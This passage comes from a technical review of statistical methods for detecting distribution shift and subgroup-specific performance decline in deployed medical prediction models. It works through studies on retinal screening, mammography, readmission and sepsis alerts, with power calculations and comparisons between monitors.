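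Accuracy and sensitivity can also rank the groups in opposite orders. The model grades photographs more accurately for White patients than for Indian patients, but it misses a much larger share of serious disease in White patients. The table's figures imply that about 9% of White patients' photographs show serious disease, compared with about 35% of Indian patients', so missed cases hardly lower the accuracy for White patients. If a hospital started to see mainly White patients, an accuracy monitor would show an improvement while the share of serious disease missed rose from 34% to 46%.

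### What "a sample of 1,000" means

Koch and colleagues simulated a shift by including everyone in the source sample but only one subgroup in the target sample. They tried three tests: a classifier two-sample test that compares average raw scores, an MMD test with a learned kernel, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the grading model's outputs. All three had a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

In the study's main result, the classifier test detected the shifts in image quality and in other eye diseases every time "at a sample size of 1000". That sample consisted of 500 new photographs to train the classifier and another 500 for the test. The method also needed the same numbers of old photographs, which a manufacturer would already have.

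The detector needs far fewer test photographs than the headline result suggests if it has been trained on enough data. The table shows the power of the classifier test after training on 1,000 photographs from each side. The columns give the number of test photographs from each side.

| Target contains only | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 36% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
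| One ethnic group (average) | 39% | 63% | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Photographs of "adequate" quality | 14% | 29% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Female patients | 6% | 7% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

The detection rate in the last row is no higher than the false-alarm rate. With 500 test photographs, the classifier test detected the change in the mix of sexes 79% of the time, but only after training on 30,000 photographs. The other two tests never detected it.

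The kernel test was weaker on most shifts. With 500 test photographs, it detected the change in quality only 42% of the time. It used smaller versions of the photographs, 96 pixels wide instead of 512, because the full versions needed too much memory. The smaller size explains only part of the gap, since a classifier test on the same small versions still detected the change 98% of the time.

The easiest shift to detect was to photographs that human graders had rejected as too poor to interpret, which were absent from the source sample. The classifier test and the tests on model outputs detected this shift every time with about 50 test photographs. The classifier test also used 100 new photographs for training, so it used about 150 in all.

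### How much the size of the shift explains

These shifts look equally extreme, since each leaves only one group in the target, but they differ a great deal in size. When a subgroup's share goes from π to 1, the composition formula gives

TV(P, Q) = (1 − π) TV(P_group, P_rest) ≤ 1 − π.

The more common a group is, the less the data can change when all other groups are removed. The change reaches its ceiling, 1 − π, only if the group can be identified from every photograph. The table compares these ceilings with the measured power. The third column applies the formula for classifier accuracy to an ideal detector that always recognises the group, and its smallest figures are rough. The last column comes from Koch and colleagues' 2023 study, which used all the available training photographs.

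| Target contains only | Ceiling | Ideal test sample per side, for 80% power | Power with 100 per side, 1,000 for training | Power with 100 per side, all training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 0.9 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| "Adequate" quality | 0.6 | 8 | 81% | 100% |
| Female patients | 0.4 | 19 | 8% | 78% |
| Latin American patients | 0.3 | 34 | – | – |

For the first three shifts, power falls as the ceiling falls, and the ethnic groups show the same effect more clearly. White, African and Asian patients each made up between 5% and 11% of the photographs, so their ceilings are about 0.9. The classifier test detected a shift to any one of these groups every time after training on 100 to 500 photographs. For Latin American patients, whose ceiling is about a third as high, it needed 2,000 photographs to detect the shift nearly every time. By the inverse-square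 rule, it should need about nine times as many photographs for this group, and the measured ratio is between 4 and 20.

Koch and colleagues explain the result by saying that a shift towards a rare group resembles a shift to a new kind of image. The ceiling is a simpler explanation. A sample that was already 70% Latin American cannot change much by becoming 100% Latin American, and this would be true even if every group looked equally distinctive.

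The size of the shift does not explain the result for sex. The ceiling for sex is higher than the one for Latin American patients, yet the detector needed at least 15 times as many training photographs for sex. An ideal detector would need only 19 test photographs per side.

### Why a change in sex is so hard to see

Neural networks can learn to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, which ophthalmologists cannot do. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, trained networks on about 2,500 photographs and reached an AUC of at most 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached 0.80 with 135,667 photographs from a varied clinical population. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) reports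 0.97 after training on data from 284,335 patients. The populations differ, so these figures do not form a clean learning curve, but they show that retinal photographs contain information about sex and that networks need a lot of data to learn it.

A shift detector has a harder task than these networks because its photographs are labelled only as old or new, not as men's or women's. 60% of the old photographs also come from women, so the average difference between old and new photographs is only 0.4 times the difference between men's and women's. By the inverse-square rule, learning the same distinction takes about six times as many photographs, or roughly 15,000 instead of Berk and colleagues' 2,500. This rough estimate is consistent with a detector that fails after 1,000 photographs and mostly succeeds after 30,000.

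Once the detector has learned the difference, the test itself needs fairly few photographs. Suppose the detector's scores separate women from men with an AUC of 0.80 and are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each sex. Comparing the average scores of old and new photographs then requires about 80 of each for 80% power. In the 2023 study, 100 of each gave 78% power.

When the detector was trained on all the training data, detecting each of the shifts in quality, sex and other eye diseases took very roughly five times the ideal test sample. This suggests that the number of photographs needed for the test depends mainly on the size of the composition shift, and the number needed to train the detector depends mainly on how visible the group is, though three shifts are too few to establish a rule.

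How easily a shift can be detected also depends on the detector. When Koch and colleagues shrank the photographs to 96 pixels, power to detect the change in sex fell from 100% to 66% with 500 test photographs, so some of the evidence must be in fine detail. After training on 1,000 photographs, a small network with four convolutional layers had only 18% power to detect the change in quality, while a much deeper network had 100%. The small network also reached 100% when trained on all the data.

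The type of image also matters. Roschewitz and colleagues changed the mix of sexes in chest X-rays, which often show the outline of the breasts. One of their shifts lowered the share of women from 44% to 25%, which has a ceiling of only 0.19. Even so, tests on summaries from self-supervised networks detected an average of 85% of the sex shifts with only 250 X-rays, without any training on the new images. Tests on summaries from two networks trained with labels, including the pneumonia model, missed the change from 44% to 25% even in large samples, probably because those networks had learned to ignore traits irrelevant to their task.

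### Photographs or patient records

Koch and colleagues used each patient's sex to create the shift but did not give it to the tests. A hospital that records sex can detect the same change from far fewer patients. If 60% of patients are normally women, the chance that six patients in a row are all women is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so a test on the records could raise an alarm after six patients. A hospital that photographed 100 eyes a day would take ten months to collect 30,000 photographs for the detector.

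Comparing the photographs is therefore most useful for attributes that nobody records. Koch and colleagues argue that image quality and other eye diseases are often unrecorded, especially after a product goes on sale. Roschewitz and colleagues add that checking records detects only changes in the recorded attributes, and misses a change in prevalence.

Missing the change in sex would also have done little harm in this dataset, because the model performed about as well for women as for patients overall. The same is true of Latin American patients. The ceiling partly explains this. A group that supplies most of the cases also dominates the average, so its error rate cannot be far from the overall one unless the remaining patients differ greatly. But a subtle attribute can still matter, because a model could do much worse for one half of the patients than for the other, and detecting a change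 in their balance from photographs alone would take a long time.

Sampling photographs at random also made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. The dataset has about four photographs per patient, so 500 consecutive photographs from a clinic might come from only 125 people. Photographs of the same person resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than photographs of different people. A test that treats them as independent can raise too many false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues avoided this problem with mammograms by keeping the four images of each exam together when they drew samples and shuffled them.

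### Partial shifts

Few hospitals lose all but one group of patients, so Koch and colleagues studied weaker shifts by sampling low-quality photographs 5, 10 or 100 times as often as the others. All three tests did better as this factor rose, and the classifier test lost the least power at low factors. In the 2023 study, which used a larger training set, the classifier test was reliable even at a factor of 5.

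A factor of 5 is still a large shift, because low-quality photographs were common to begin with. If a group with share π appears w times as often, its new share is

π′ = wπ / (wπ + 1 − π).

The table counts the "adequate" photographs as low-quality and takes their share to be 40%. The last column uses the inverse-square rule to compare each shift with a total shift. The bottom row shows a milder shift that the experiment did not include.

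| Factor | New share | Ceiling | Test sample, compared with a total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 0.59 | 1.05 times |
| 10 | 87% | 0.47 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 77% | 0.37 | 2.6 times |
| 1.23 | 45% | 0.05 | 144 times |

A factor of 5 is thus more than half as large as the total shift, so the experiment covers only a narrow range of sizes. With 1,000 training photographs, the test needed about 100 test photographs per side to detect the total shift with 81% power. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, it would need about 14,400, even if the detector recognised low quality just as well. The detector would probably do worse, because the training photographs would also differ less. Koch and colleagues' figures therefore show how well a test can detect a product's move to a very different set of hospitals, but they provide little information about detecting slow changes at a single hospital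 from year to year.

### When the model's outputs hide the change

Tests on the grading model's outputs detected the shift to patients with other eye diseases perfectly from 100 test photographs. Koch and colleagues suggest that these diseases affect the model's grades. Their performance figures suggest that a change in prevalence also made the shift easier to detect. About 40% of the photographs in this group show retinopathy serious enough for referral, compared with 14% overall. The model flags more than a third of the photographs in this group but about 11% of all photographs, and a test on outputs can easily detect a difference that large.

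The tests on outputs did badly in two experiments in the 2023 study that kept the frequency of the outcomes roughly constant. In one, Koch and colleagues took a set of handwritten digits and covered part of each digit with a rectangle in half of the images. They trained a classifier on the mixture and then gave it only covered digits, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.9%. The classifier test and the kernel test detected the shift reliably with 100 images, but the tests on outputs had low power even with 500.

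The other experiment used microscope images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, which prepare and stain their tissue differently. A model trained on all five found tumours with 86% accuracy overall, but between 76% and 93% at individual hospitals. Each target sample came from a single hospital. The classifier test detected these shifts very reliably, and the kernel test did well once the sample had about 50 images. The tests on outputs were much weaker, and their power varied widely between hospitals.

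A model can become much less accurate without changing how often it gives each answer. About half of the tissue images contained a tumour. If a model mistakes 24% of the healthy images for tumours and 24% of the tumours for healthy tissue, it still reports a tumour in about half of all images, as it would if both error rates were 7%. Tests on the model's outputs can then detect the change only if its confidence also changes. A manufacturer that relied on these tests could miss a move to the hospital where the model is 76% accurate, although a test on the images would easily detect the different stains.

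### Small changes in the daily mix

These experiments all compare one old sample with one new one. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, instead simulated a clinic that takes 100 chest X-rays a day. They measured how closely each image resembled the average adult X-ray and ran a CUSUM on the daily averages. Halfway through the simulation, they began mixing in children's X-rays, which made up 3% to 5% of each day's images.

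The monitor detected this change in the mix rapidly, although it was far smaller than any that Koch and colleagues studied. This was possible because each child's X-ray looks unusual on its own. A simple threshold on the same similarity score flagged 89% of the children's X-rays and 11% of the adults'. Four children among 100 patients would therefore add about three flags to a background of about eleven. That increase is roughly one standard deviation of the daily count, enough for a CUSUM to detect in several days. An outlier score would be much less useful for detecting a change in the mix of men and women, because no individual image would look unusual.

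The CUSUM detected the change quickly, but it also gave several false alarms in the first month, before anything had changed. With the common settings that Zamzmi and colleagues describe, it should give a false alarm only about once in 170 days if the daily averages are independent and normally distributed. The higher rate suggests that the limits, which came from the training images, did not fit the incoming ones.

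Accumulating evidence across days also helped with other images. When the share of wrongly oriented CT slices rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, the CUSUM raised an alarm after two days. A rule that checked each day separately against a threshold of three standard deviations took a week to raise an alarm and then returned to normal.

### Tracking sensitivity as the mix changes

A monitor with labels can directly measure whether a new mix of patients lowers the model's performance. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, trained a model on mammograms from Emory University. It detected 68% of the positive cases, those that radiologists had rated as suspicious or worse. This sensitivity declined with age and was only 51% for White women aged 80 or over.

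They then simulated 200 batches of 1,000 mammograms. The first 100 batches had roughly the usual mix of patients. In the last 100, the share of one poorly served group was 30 percentage points higher. They used a CUSUM to track the model's sensitivity from batch to batch.

| Group whose share rose | False alarms in the first 100 batches | Delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients | 1 | 1 batch |
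| Patients aged 80 or over | 4 | 2 batches |

These delays are surprisingly short. A batch of 1,000 mammograms contains only about 34 positive cases, so its measured sensitivity varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The method subtracted an allowance of 6 points from each batch's decline, added up the results, and raised an alarm when the total reached four standard deviations, or about 32 points. Even if the model had missed every positive case among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, sensitivity would have fallen by only 23 points, and the alarm would have taken about two batches. The real decline must have been smaller, since Kundu and colleagues found no significant difference in sensitivity for this group, which had only 67 positive images in the whole dataset. Chance probably shortened the delays, unless the threshold was lower than this calculation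 implies.

Kundu and colleagues report false alarms and detection delays only for the 30-point change. For other sizes, they report how far the CUSUM total had moved by the end of the simulation. It fell quickly with even a slight increase in patients aged 80 or over, but slowly with more patients in their sixties. With a different model and dataset, changes in the age mix had little effect. The composition formula predicts such differences, because the same change in shares lowers overall sensitivity more when the growing group's sensitivity is further below everyone else's.

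They set the allowance to zero for those comparisons, so small declines could add up. With the 6-point allowance from the table, small changes in the mix would rarely trigger an alarm. If sensitivity is 51% for all patients aged 80 or over, as it was for the White women among them, a 30-point rise in the age group's share lowers overall sensitivity by 6 or 7 points, barely more than the allowance. A 10-point rise lowers it by about 2 points, so the CUSUM would reach its threshold only through chance fluctuations.

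## Experiments: when a model fails for one subgroup only

When a model starts failing for one subgroup, the inputs may look the same as before. Most experiments therefore track the model's errors. They change the behaviour of one subgroup, leave the others unchanged, and count how often a monitor detects the change.

### Drift in a random slice of loan applicants

*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) simulated loan applications. Each applicant has nine attributes, such as salary, age and education, and a fixed rule decides who gets the loan. A small decision tree learned the rule from 10,000 applicants and then made predictions for 200 batches of 1,000 new applicants. In half of the runs, a different rule gradually replaced the first one, but only for a random subgroup, such as less educated people aged 29 to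 77 in one postcode. The subgroup made up between 1% and 100% of applicants. In the other half, nothing changed.

Four standard detectors monitored the tree's errors. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far. EDDM tracks the distance between successive errors. HDDM and FHDDM use Hoeffding's inequality to compare recent results with older ones. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup contained about 10% of applicants or more, and none was satisfactory below that. Missed drifts became more common as the subgroup shrank, with the increase starting at a smaller subgroup size for DDM than for EDDM. False alarms did not become more common, which is unsurprising because the runs without drift had no affected subgroup.

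In one example, the subgroup made up 2% of applicants. The tree's accuracy on this subgroup fell to zero, but its overall accuracy fell by only about two points, as the dilution formula predicts.

The 10% mark reflects a limit of these detectors, because the data contain enough evidence to detect the change in smaller subgroups. On average, the new rule applied to about 5% of the subgroup's cases in the first 50 batches and 95% in the last 50. If the rule reduced accuracy on the subgroup from 100% to zero, even a subgroup of 1% would make the overall error rise by 0.9 percentage points between the first 50,000 cases and the last 50,000, which is at least 2.8 standard errors. A detector that reacts to short runs of errors responds faster but leaves much of this evidence unused.

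Some of the missed drifts may also have been harmless. Two lending rules can give the same decision for most people in a narrow subgroup, in which case replacing one with the other changes almost no decisions. The benchmark varies the size of the subgroup, but the severity of the failure within it depends on which two rules the program drew by chance.

### Watching every recorded subgroup

If nobody knows which subgroup will fail, a monitor can track all of them. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, do this with a method called DriftInspector:

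1. During training, list every subgroup that some combination of recorded attributes defines and that contains at least 1% of the cases. "Women under 36 who work in the private sector" is one example.
2. Choose a reference window of labelled cases from a normal period, and a current window of the latest labelled cases.
3. Calculate the model's accuracy for every subgroup in both windows.
4. Divide the difference between the two accuracies by its standard error, which gives a t statistic for each subgroup.
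5. Raise an alarm if any t statistic is above 5.

If the model is right on r of a subgroup's n cases, DriftInspector estimates its accuracy as μ = (r + 1)/(n + 2), with a variance of ν = μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3). The statistic is then

t = |μ_reference − μ_current| / √(ν_reference + ν_current).

The added 1 and 2 pull the estimated accuracy of small subgroups towards 50%, so three right answers out of three do not count as perfect accuracy. The list also includes the whole population, so DriftInspector can detect a failure that affects everyone.

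Giobergia and de Alfaro tested DriftInspector on two datasets. Adult contains census records of 48,842 people, from which a model predicts income. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, from which a model predicts whether a person is labelled attractive. Giobergia and de Alfaro chose this label because it is subjective and may drift, and they do not endorse such models. DriftInspector monitored 192,099 subgroups on Adult and 26,597 on CelebA. In each run with drift, the researchers picked one subgroup and either flipped labels in it (Adult) or blurred its photographs (CelebA).

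The table compares DriftInspector with three detectors that track only overall accuracy. Page–Hinkley is related to CUSUM, and ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window whose length it adjusts. DDM's false-alarm rates follow from its reported accuracy and miss rate.

| Method | Missed drifts, Adult | False alarms, Adult | Missed drifts, CelebA | False alarms, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
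| DriftInspector | 15% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| DDM | 25% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Page–Hinkley | 26% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| ADWIN | 45% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

These averages cover subgroups of many sizes, so they understate the difference for small ones. On Adult, all the methods were nearly perfect when the subgroup contained 10% of people or more, and DriftInspector's advantage came from smaller subgroups.

The sample-size formulas predict this pattern. Each window on Adult held about 4,070 people. The table shows the smallest subgroup whose failure a test would detect with 80% power, if the model starts out 88% accurate for everyone. The middle column is for a single test of overall accuracy at the 5% level, and the last is for a test that requires a t statistic above 5.

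| Fall in the subgroup's accuracy | Smallest share, overall accuracy | Smallest share, DriftInspector |
|---|---|---|
| 76 points (every label flipped) | 2.4% | 1% (the minimum it lists) |
| 38 points | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| 19 points | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| 10 points | 18% | 23% |

With the amount of data fixed, halving the fall doubles the smallest share that the overall test can detect and roughly triples or quadruples the smallest share that DriftInspector can detect. These are the 1/π² and 1/π rules in another form. DriftInspector's advantage is therefore greatest for severe failures in small subgroups. For a mild failure in a large subgroup, the overall test does slightly better because it does not have to correct for 192,099 comparisons.

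### What so many comparisons cost

Giobergia and de Alfaro chose the threshold of 5 by experiment. They looked for the value that best separated runs with drift from runs without it. For subgroups below 10% of the data, that value stayed close to 5.

The Bonferroni correction gives almost the same answer. A normal variable falls more than 5 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, about once in 1.7 million tries. With 192,099 subgroups, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 11%, and with CelebA's 26,597 it is at most 1.5%. The measured rate on Adult was 1.6%, well below the 11% limit. The subgroups share many members, so their accuracies tend to rise and fall together, and the real chance of at least one false alarm is lower than the sum of the separate chances.

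Raising the threshold from 1.645, the value for a single one-sided test, to 5 multiplies the required sample by about 5.5. Monitoring the overall rate instead of the affected subgroup multiplies it by roughly 1/π, where π is the subgroup's share of the data. Testing a long list of subgroups at the higher threshold therefore requires a smaller sample than monitoring the overall rate when the affected share is below about 18%.

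The threshold does not work well on every dataset. On simulated readings from a faulty digital display, DriftInspector raised false alarms in 45% of the runs without drift. The normal approximation may be part of the cause.

### Which subgroup failed?

Overlap between subgroups lowers the false-alarm rate but makes an alarm harder to interpret. In one CelebA run, Giobergia and de Alfaro blurred photographs of young people with big lips, lipstick and wavy hair, who made up 7.5% of the test set. The model's accuracy for this subgroup fell by 62 points, with a t statistic of 39.8, but sixteen other subgroups had higher t statistics. The subgroup with the highest had the same four traits plus heavy make-up, an oval face and arched eyebrows, and the model's accuracy for it fell by 91 points.

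Everyone in that narrower subgroup also belonged to the target, so the ranking was not exactly wrong. The model may have predicted the same label for most blurred faces, which would cause the most errors where nearly everyone had the opposite label. Broader subgroups also appeared on the list, because they contained many of the blurred photographs.

A hospital that received such a list would have to work out which subgroups describe the fault and which merely overlap with it. One remedy is to drop a subgroup if removing one of its traits barely changes the t statistic. After this pruning, the true target ranked second. Rankings were less reliable on Adult than on CelebA. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, DriftInspector's ten highest-ranked subgroups scored 0.71 on Adult, compared with 0.15 for random order, and 0.98 on CelebA, compared with 0.31.

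### Searching without a list

DriftInspector can find only subgroups that a few recorded attributes describe. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, take a different approach and train a second model to predict where the first one goes wrong. They test calibration, so a subgroup counts as failing if its true risk differs from the predicted risk by more than a tolerance δ. The version of the test that looks for risks the model underestimates works as follows:

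1. Split the labelled cases into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, fit several models that predict the residual, which is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the predicted risk and the tolerance.
3. Sort the test cases from the largest predicted residual to the smallest.
4. Go down the sorted list and keep a running total of actual residual × predicted residual. Record its highest value over all the models.
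5. Simulate outcomes as if every patient's true risk were exactly δ above the prediction, and recalculate the highest value. Repeat this many times, and reject the model if the real value exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

This is a CUSUM that runs through patients in order of suspicion instead of time. If the first model fails for a subgroup and the second model has found it, the subgroup's members are at the top of the list. Suppose the first model gives them a 45% risk of dying and 60% die. Each patient then adds an average of 12.5 points to the total, which is the 15-point gap minus a tolerance of 2.5 points. The total levels off or falls once the list reaches patients whose predicted risks are about right, so the position of the peak roughly indicates the size of the subgroup.

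Trying several second-stage models requires little extra evidence, because the evidence required in the paper's bound on power depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. With 2,000 test cases, going from one model to 100 raises the number of test cases in the bound by about 43%. As the subgroup shrinks, the sample size that the bound guarantees is sufficient grows roughly as 1/π², because the bound averages the signal over all patients. The test can do better than the bound if the second model predicts residuals close to zero for everybody outside the subgroup, since those patients then add little noise to the total.

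In simulations, the test had more power than four alternatives at every setting. In some settings, it had more than twice the power of one alternative, which sorts patients into bins by predicted residual. This advantage was clearest at high tolerances, where fewer patients counted as badly calibrated. But the failing subgroups contained between 25% and 80% of patients, so the simulations provide no evidence about subgroups of 1% or 5%. Raising the tolerance also shrinks both the subgroup and the amount by which its error exceeds the tolerance, so the effects of subgroup size and excess error are hard to separate.

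Feng and colleagues also audited a model that predicts death within a year for patients at a public hospital in San Francisco. They trained it on 250,000 patients and audited it on samples of 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 others. With a tolerance of 2.5 points, their test's rejection rate for underestimated risks reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. The test found no good evidence of overestimated risks. In further plots, the underestimates appeared among patients under 60 to whom the model gave a risk above 40%.

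The audit patients came from the same hospital and period as the training data, so the failure was present from the start and was not a shift. A monitor that ran the same test on new patients would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed, unless the hospital first corrected the model or ran the test on the old data for comparison.

### Testing for decay and its causes

SHIFT, the framework with which Singh and colleagues studied the readmission model, does compare old data with new. Singh and colleagues split the change into two steps:

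P(X)P(Y|X) → Q(X)P(Y|X) → Q(X)Q(Y|X).

The first step is a covariate shift, and the second is a concept shift ("outcome shift" in the paper). For each step, SHIFT tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance τ in any subgroup above a minimum size.

In the test for the second step, SHIFT searches for a subgroup by fitting two models of the error rate on half of the data, one under the old link between inputs and outcomes and one under the new link. The candidate subgroup is everyone for whom the second estimate exceeds the first by more than τ. SHIFT then uses the other half to check whether the average decay in this subgroup is above τ. Because only one candidate reaches this final test, SHIFT doesn't need to correct for thousands of comparisons. Patients outside the candidate subgroup add neither signal nor noise to the test, so the number of test cases needed grows roughly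 as 1/π. The hard part is finding the right candidate, because the training half contains few members of a small subgroup.

In one pair of simulations, a shift affected only cases with extreme values of one of ten variables. SHIFT used 8,000 cases from each side and a minimum subgroup size of 5%. The table compares SHIFT's power with that of two kernel methods, MMD and a test of conditional independence (KCI).

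| Shift in the subgroup | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between inputs and outcome | 56% | 26% | 6% |
| Inputs | 94% | 0% | 46% |

A power of 56% is modest for this much data, and the margin of error is about 14 points either way. MMD's power of 6% in the first row is barely above the false-alarm rate.

If SHIFT finds a failing subgroup, it then tests which variables explain the decay in performance. For each variable or set of variables, it tests the hypothesis that a shift in those variables alone would produce the same losses. SHIFT keeps every explanation that the test doesn't reject, so many remain when the dataset is too small to reject them. In one simulation, two variables shifted but only one affected the model's accuracy. SHIFT identified that one, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged both.

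Besides the readmission model, Singh and colleagues analysed a model that predicts who has public health insurance. They trained it on census data from 3,166 people in Nebraska and applied it to 12,000 people in Louisiana. Its accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana overall and 19.4 points lower in a subgroup containing about half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT identified demographic variables as a sufficient explanation, and the researchers used this result to update the model for that subgroup only.

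The targeted update raised the AUC in Louisiana from 0.69 to 0.75, and retraining on everybody with all variables raised it to 0.73, but their confidence intervals overlap. Retraining on everybody also harmed one subgroup, where its AUC was only 0.42, compared with 0.66 for the targeted update, although both figures are very uncertain. In both real cases, the failing subgroup contained more than 40% of the new data. SHIFT has not yet been shown to find a subgroup that makes up only a few percent of a real dataset.

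### Control charts for chosen subgroups

A hospital may prefer to choose a few subgroups in advance and follow each over time. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulates this for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Doctors who see a high predicted risk may arrange an extra appointment, which can prevent the readmission and make a correct prediction look wrong. Most of the monitors in the study adjust for this.

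In the simulations, the link between patients and outcomes changed after 500 patients, and the risk of readmission moved by 10 or 20 percentage points. The change affected all patients, a subgroup with its own CUSUM chart, or a subgroup without one. The monitors had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. Charts of predictive values by subgroup did better than charts of the overall values in some settings and worse in others, depending on how widespread the change was and whether it stayed within the charted subgroup. A stricter criterion, which raises an alarm if the model's predictions in any charted group are more extreme than the true risks, worked best in every setting. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was milder or affected fewer patients.

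The charted subgroup contained about 40% of patients. The uncharted one contained 35% according to the paper, though the paper's subgroup definitions imply closer to 30%. The definitions also imply that 85% of the patients in the uncharted subgroup belonged to the charted one, where they made up about 60% of patients. Because of this overlap, the experiment was a fairly mild test of monitoring the wrong subgroup.

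A mismatch between the watched group and the affected patients makes a fault harder to detect, by the same algebra as the dilution of a shift. If a share c of the watched group is affected, the group's error rises by c times the full amount, so detecting the rise takes roughly 1/c² times as many cases from the group. The table applies the error-rate formula to the earlier example, in which a fault raises the error from 10% to 30% for 5% of patients.

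| Group that the hospital watches | Patients needed in all |
|---|---|
| Exactly the affected 5% | 386 |
| A group of 10% that contains them | 689 |
| Half of the affected patients | 773 |
| Another group of 5%, half of it affected | 1,378 |
| Everybody | 5,727 |

A chart for a group that is only half right thus needs two to four times as many patients as a chart for exactly the right group, but still far fewer than a chart of the overall error. If the watched group contains none of the affected patients, its chart cannot detect the failure with any number of patients. Charting the rest of the population as well, as Feng and colleagues did, guards against this.

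The alarm threshold can matter as much as the choice of group. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used synthetic patients to simulate a model that began to miss disease among people on Medicaid or without insurance, who made up about 30% of the total. A CUSUM on the gap in error rates between these patients and people with commercial insurance detected 40 of 48 shifts, after an average of 2.5 windows of 1,200 patients each. Of the three simulated populations, one produced all 27 false alarms and another produced seven of the eight misses. The population with seven misses had the noisiest baseline, so the automatic rule gave it the highest threshold. A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold could therefore get a monitor that raises too many false alarms or misses most shifts.

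### The labels these methods need

Nearly all of these methods need the true outcomes of new cases. SHIFT's test for covariate shift is a partial exception. It estimates error rates from labelled source data and needs only the inputs of new patients, but it cannot detect a change in P(Y|X).

Labels are easy to obtain when the outcome is recorded routinely, as with readmission within 30 days, but in eye screening someone has to grade each photograph. The Indian programme graded about 400 images a quarter. At that pace, filling one DriftInspector window as large as the one on Adult would take two and a half years, and the audits of the San Francisco model would take between two and a half and five years.

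Watching for missed disease is slower still, because only patients who have the disease count. Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap in detection rates between two groups that a test can find with 80% power. With n diseased patients in the smaller group, it is about

2.8 × √(0.42/n).

With 30 such patients, the gap has to be at least 33 points to be detected. In the synthetic data, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. This lack of significance is not evidence that the model treated the age groups alike.

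Of Koch and colleagues' photographs, 14% showed disease serious enough for referral. A subgroup with 5% of the photographs and the same prevalence would supply 30 diseased eyes in every 4,300 photographs. At 400 grades a quarter, specialists who graded photographs from all patients would need more than two and a half years to find those 30. If they graded only the subgroup's photographs, they would need to grade just 215.

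## Records of deployed systems

Records of deployed models seldom show when a shift began or how large it was. Three studies of hospital records avoid part of this problem because they cover the spring of 2020, when COVID-19 changed within a few weeks who was in hospital.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems and aligned the weeks by the first COVID-19 case.

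| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the first case | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 1st | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 2nd | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 3rd | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 4th | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5th | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

The last column rose partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14% by the fourth week. About 400 extra alerts a day account for the rest of the rise.

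A control chart could have signaled a change before the nurses complained. In the eight weeks before the first case, the weekly share averaged 9.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the second week's 10.6% was more than three standard deviations above that average. But the chart would have detected the cancelled operations, since staff received no more alerts that week than usual. The number of alerts clearly left its normal range only in the third and fourth weeks, about when Michigan's nurses complained. These figures pool 24 hospitals, and a chart for a single hospital would be noisier.

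Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But even accurate alerts can overwhelm ward staff, and procedures designed for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with a virus.

### Chest X-rays in Mississauga

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) replayed the arrival of COVID-19 at a Canadian hospital system, using 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a model for detecting 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Each check compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The check applied a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to the model's outputs combined with summaries from an autoencoder, a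 network that compresses images.

The model's average AUC barely changed when the pandemic began. The MMD test detected both the start and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Some of the delay came from the monitor's 30-day window, which takes 30 days to fill with new images. When patient numbers fell, the researchers widened the window until it held 500 images, which made the monitor slower just as the shift began.

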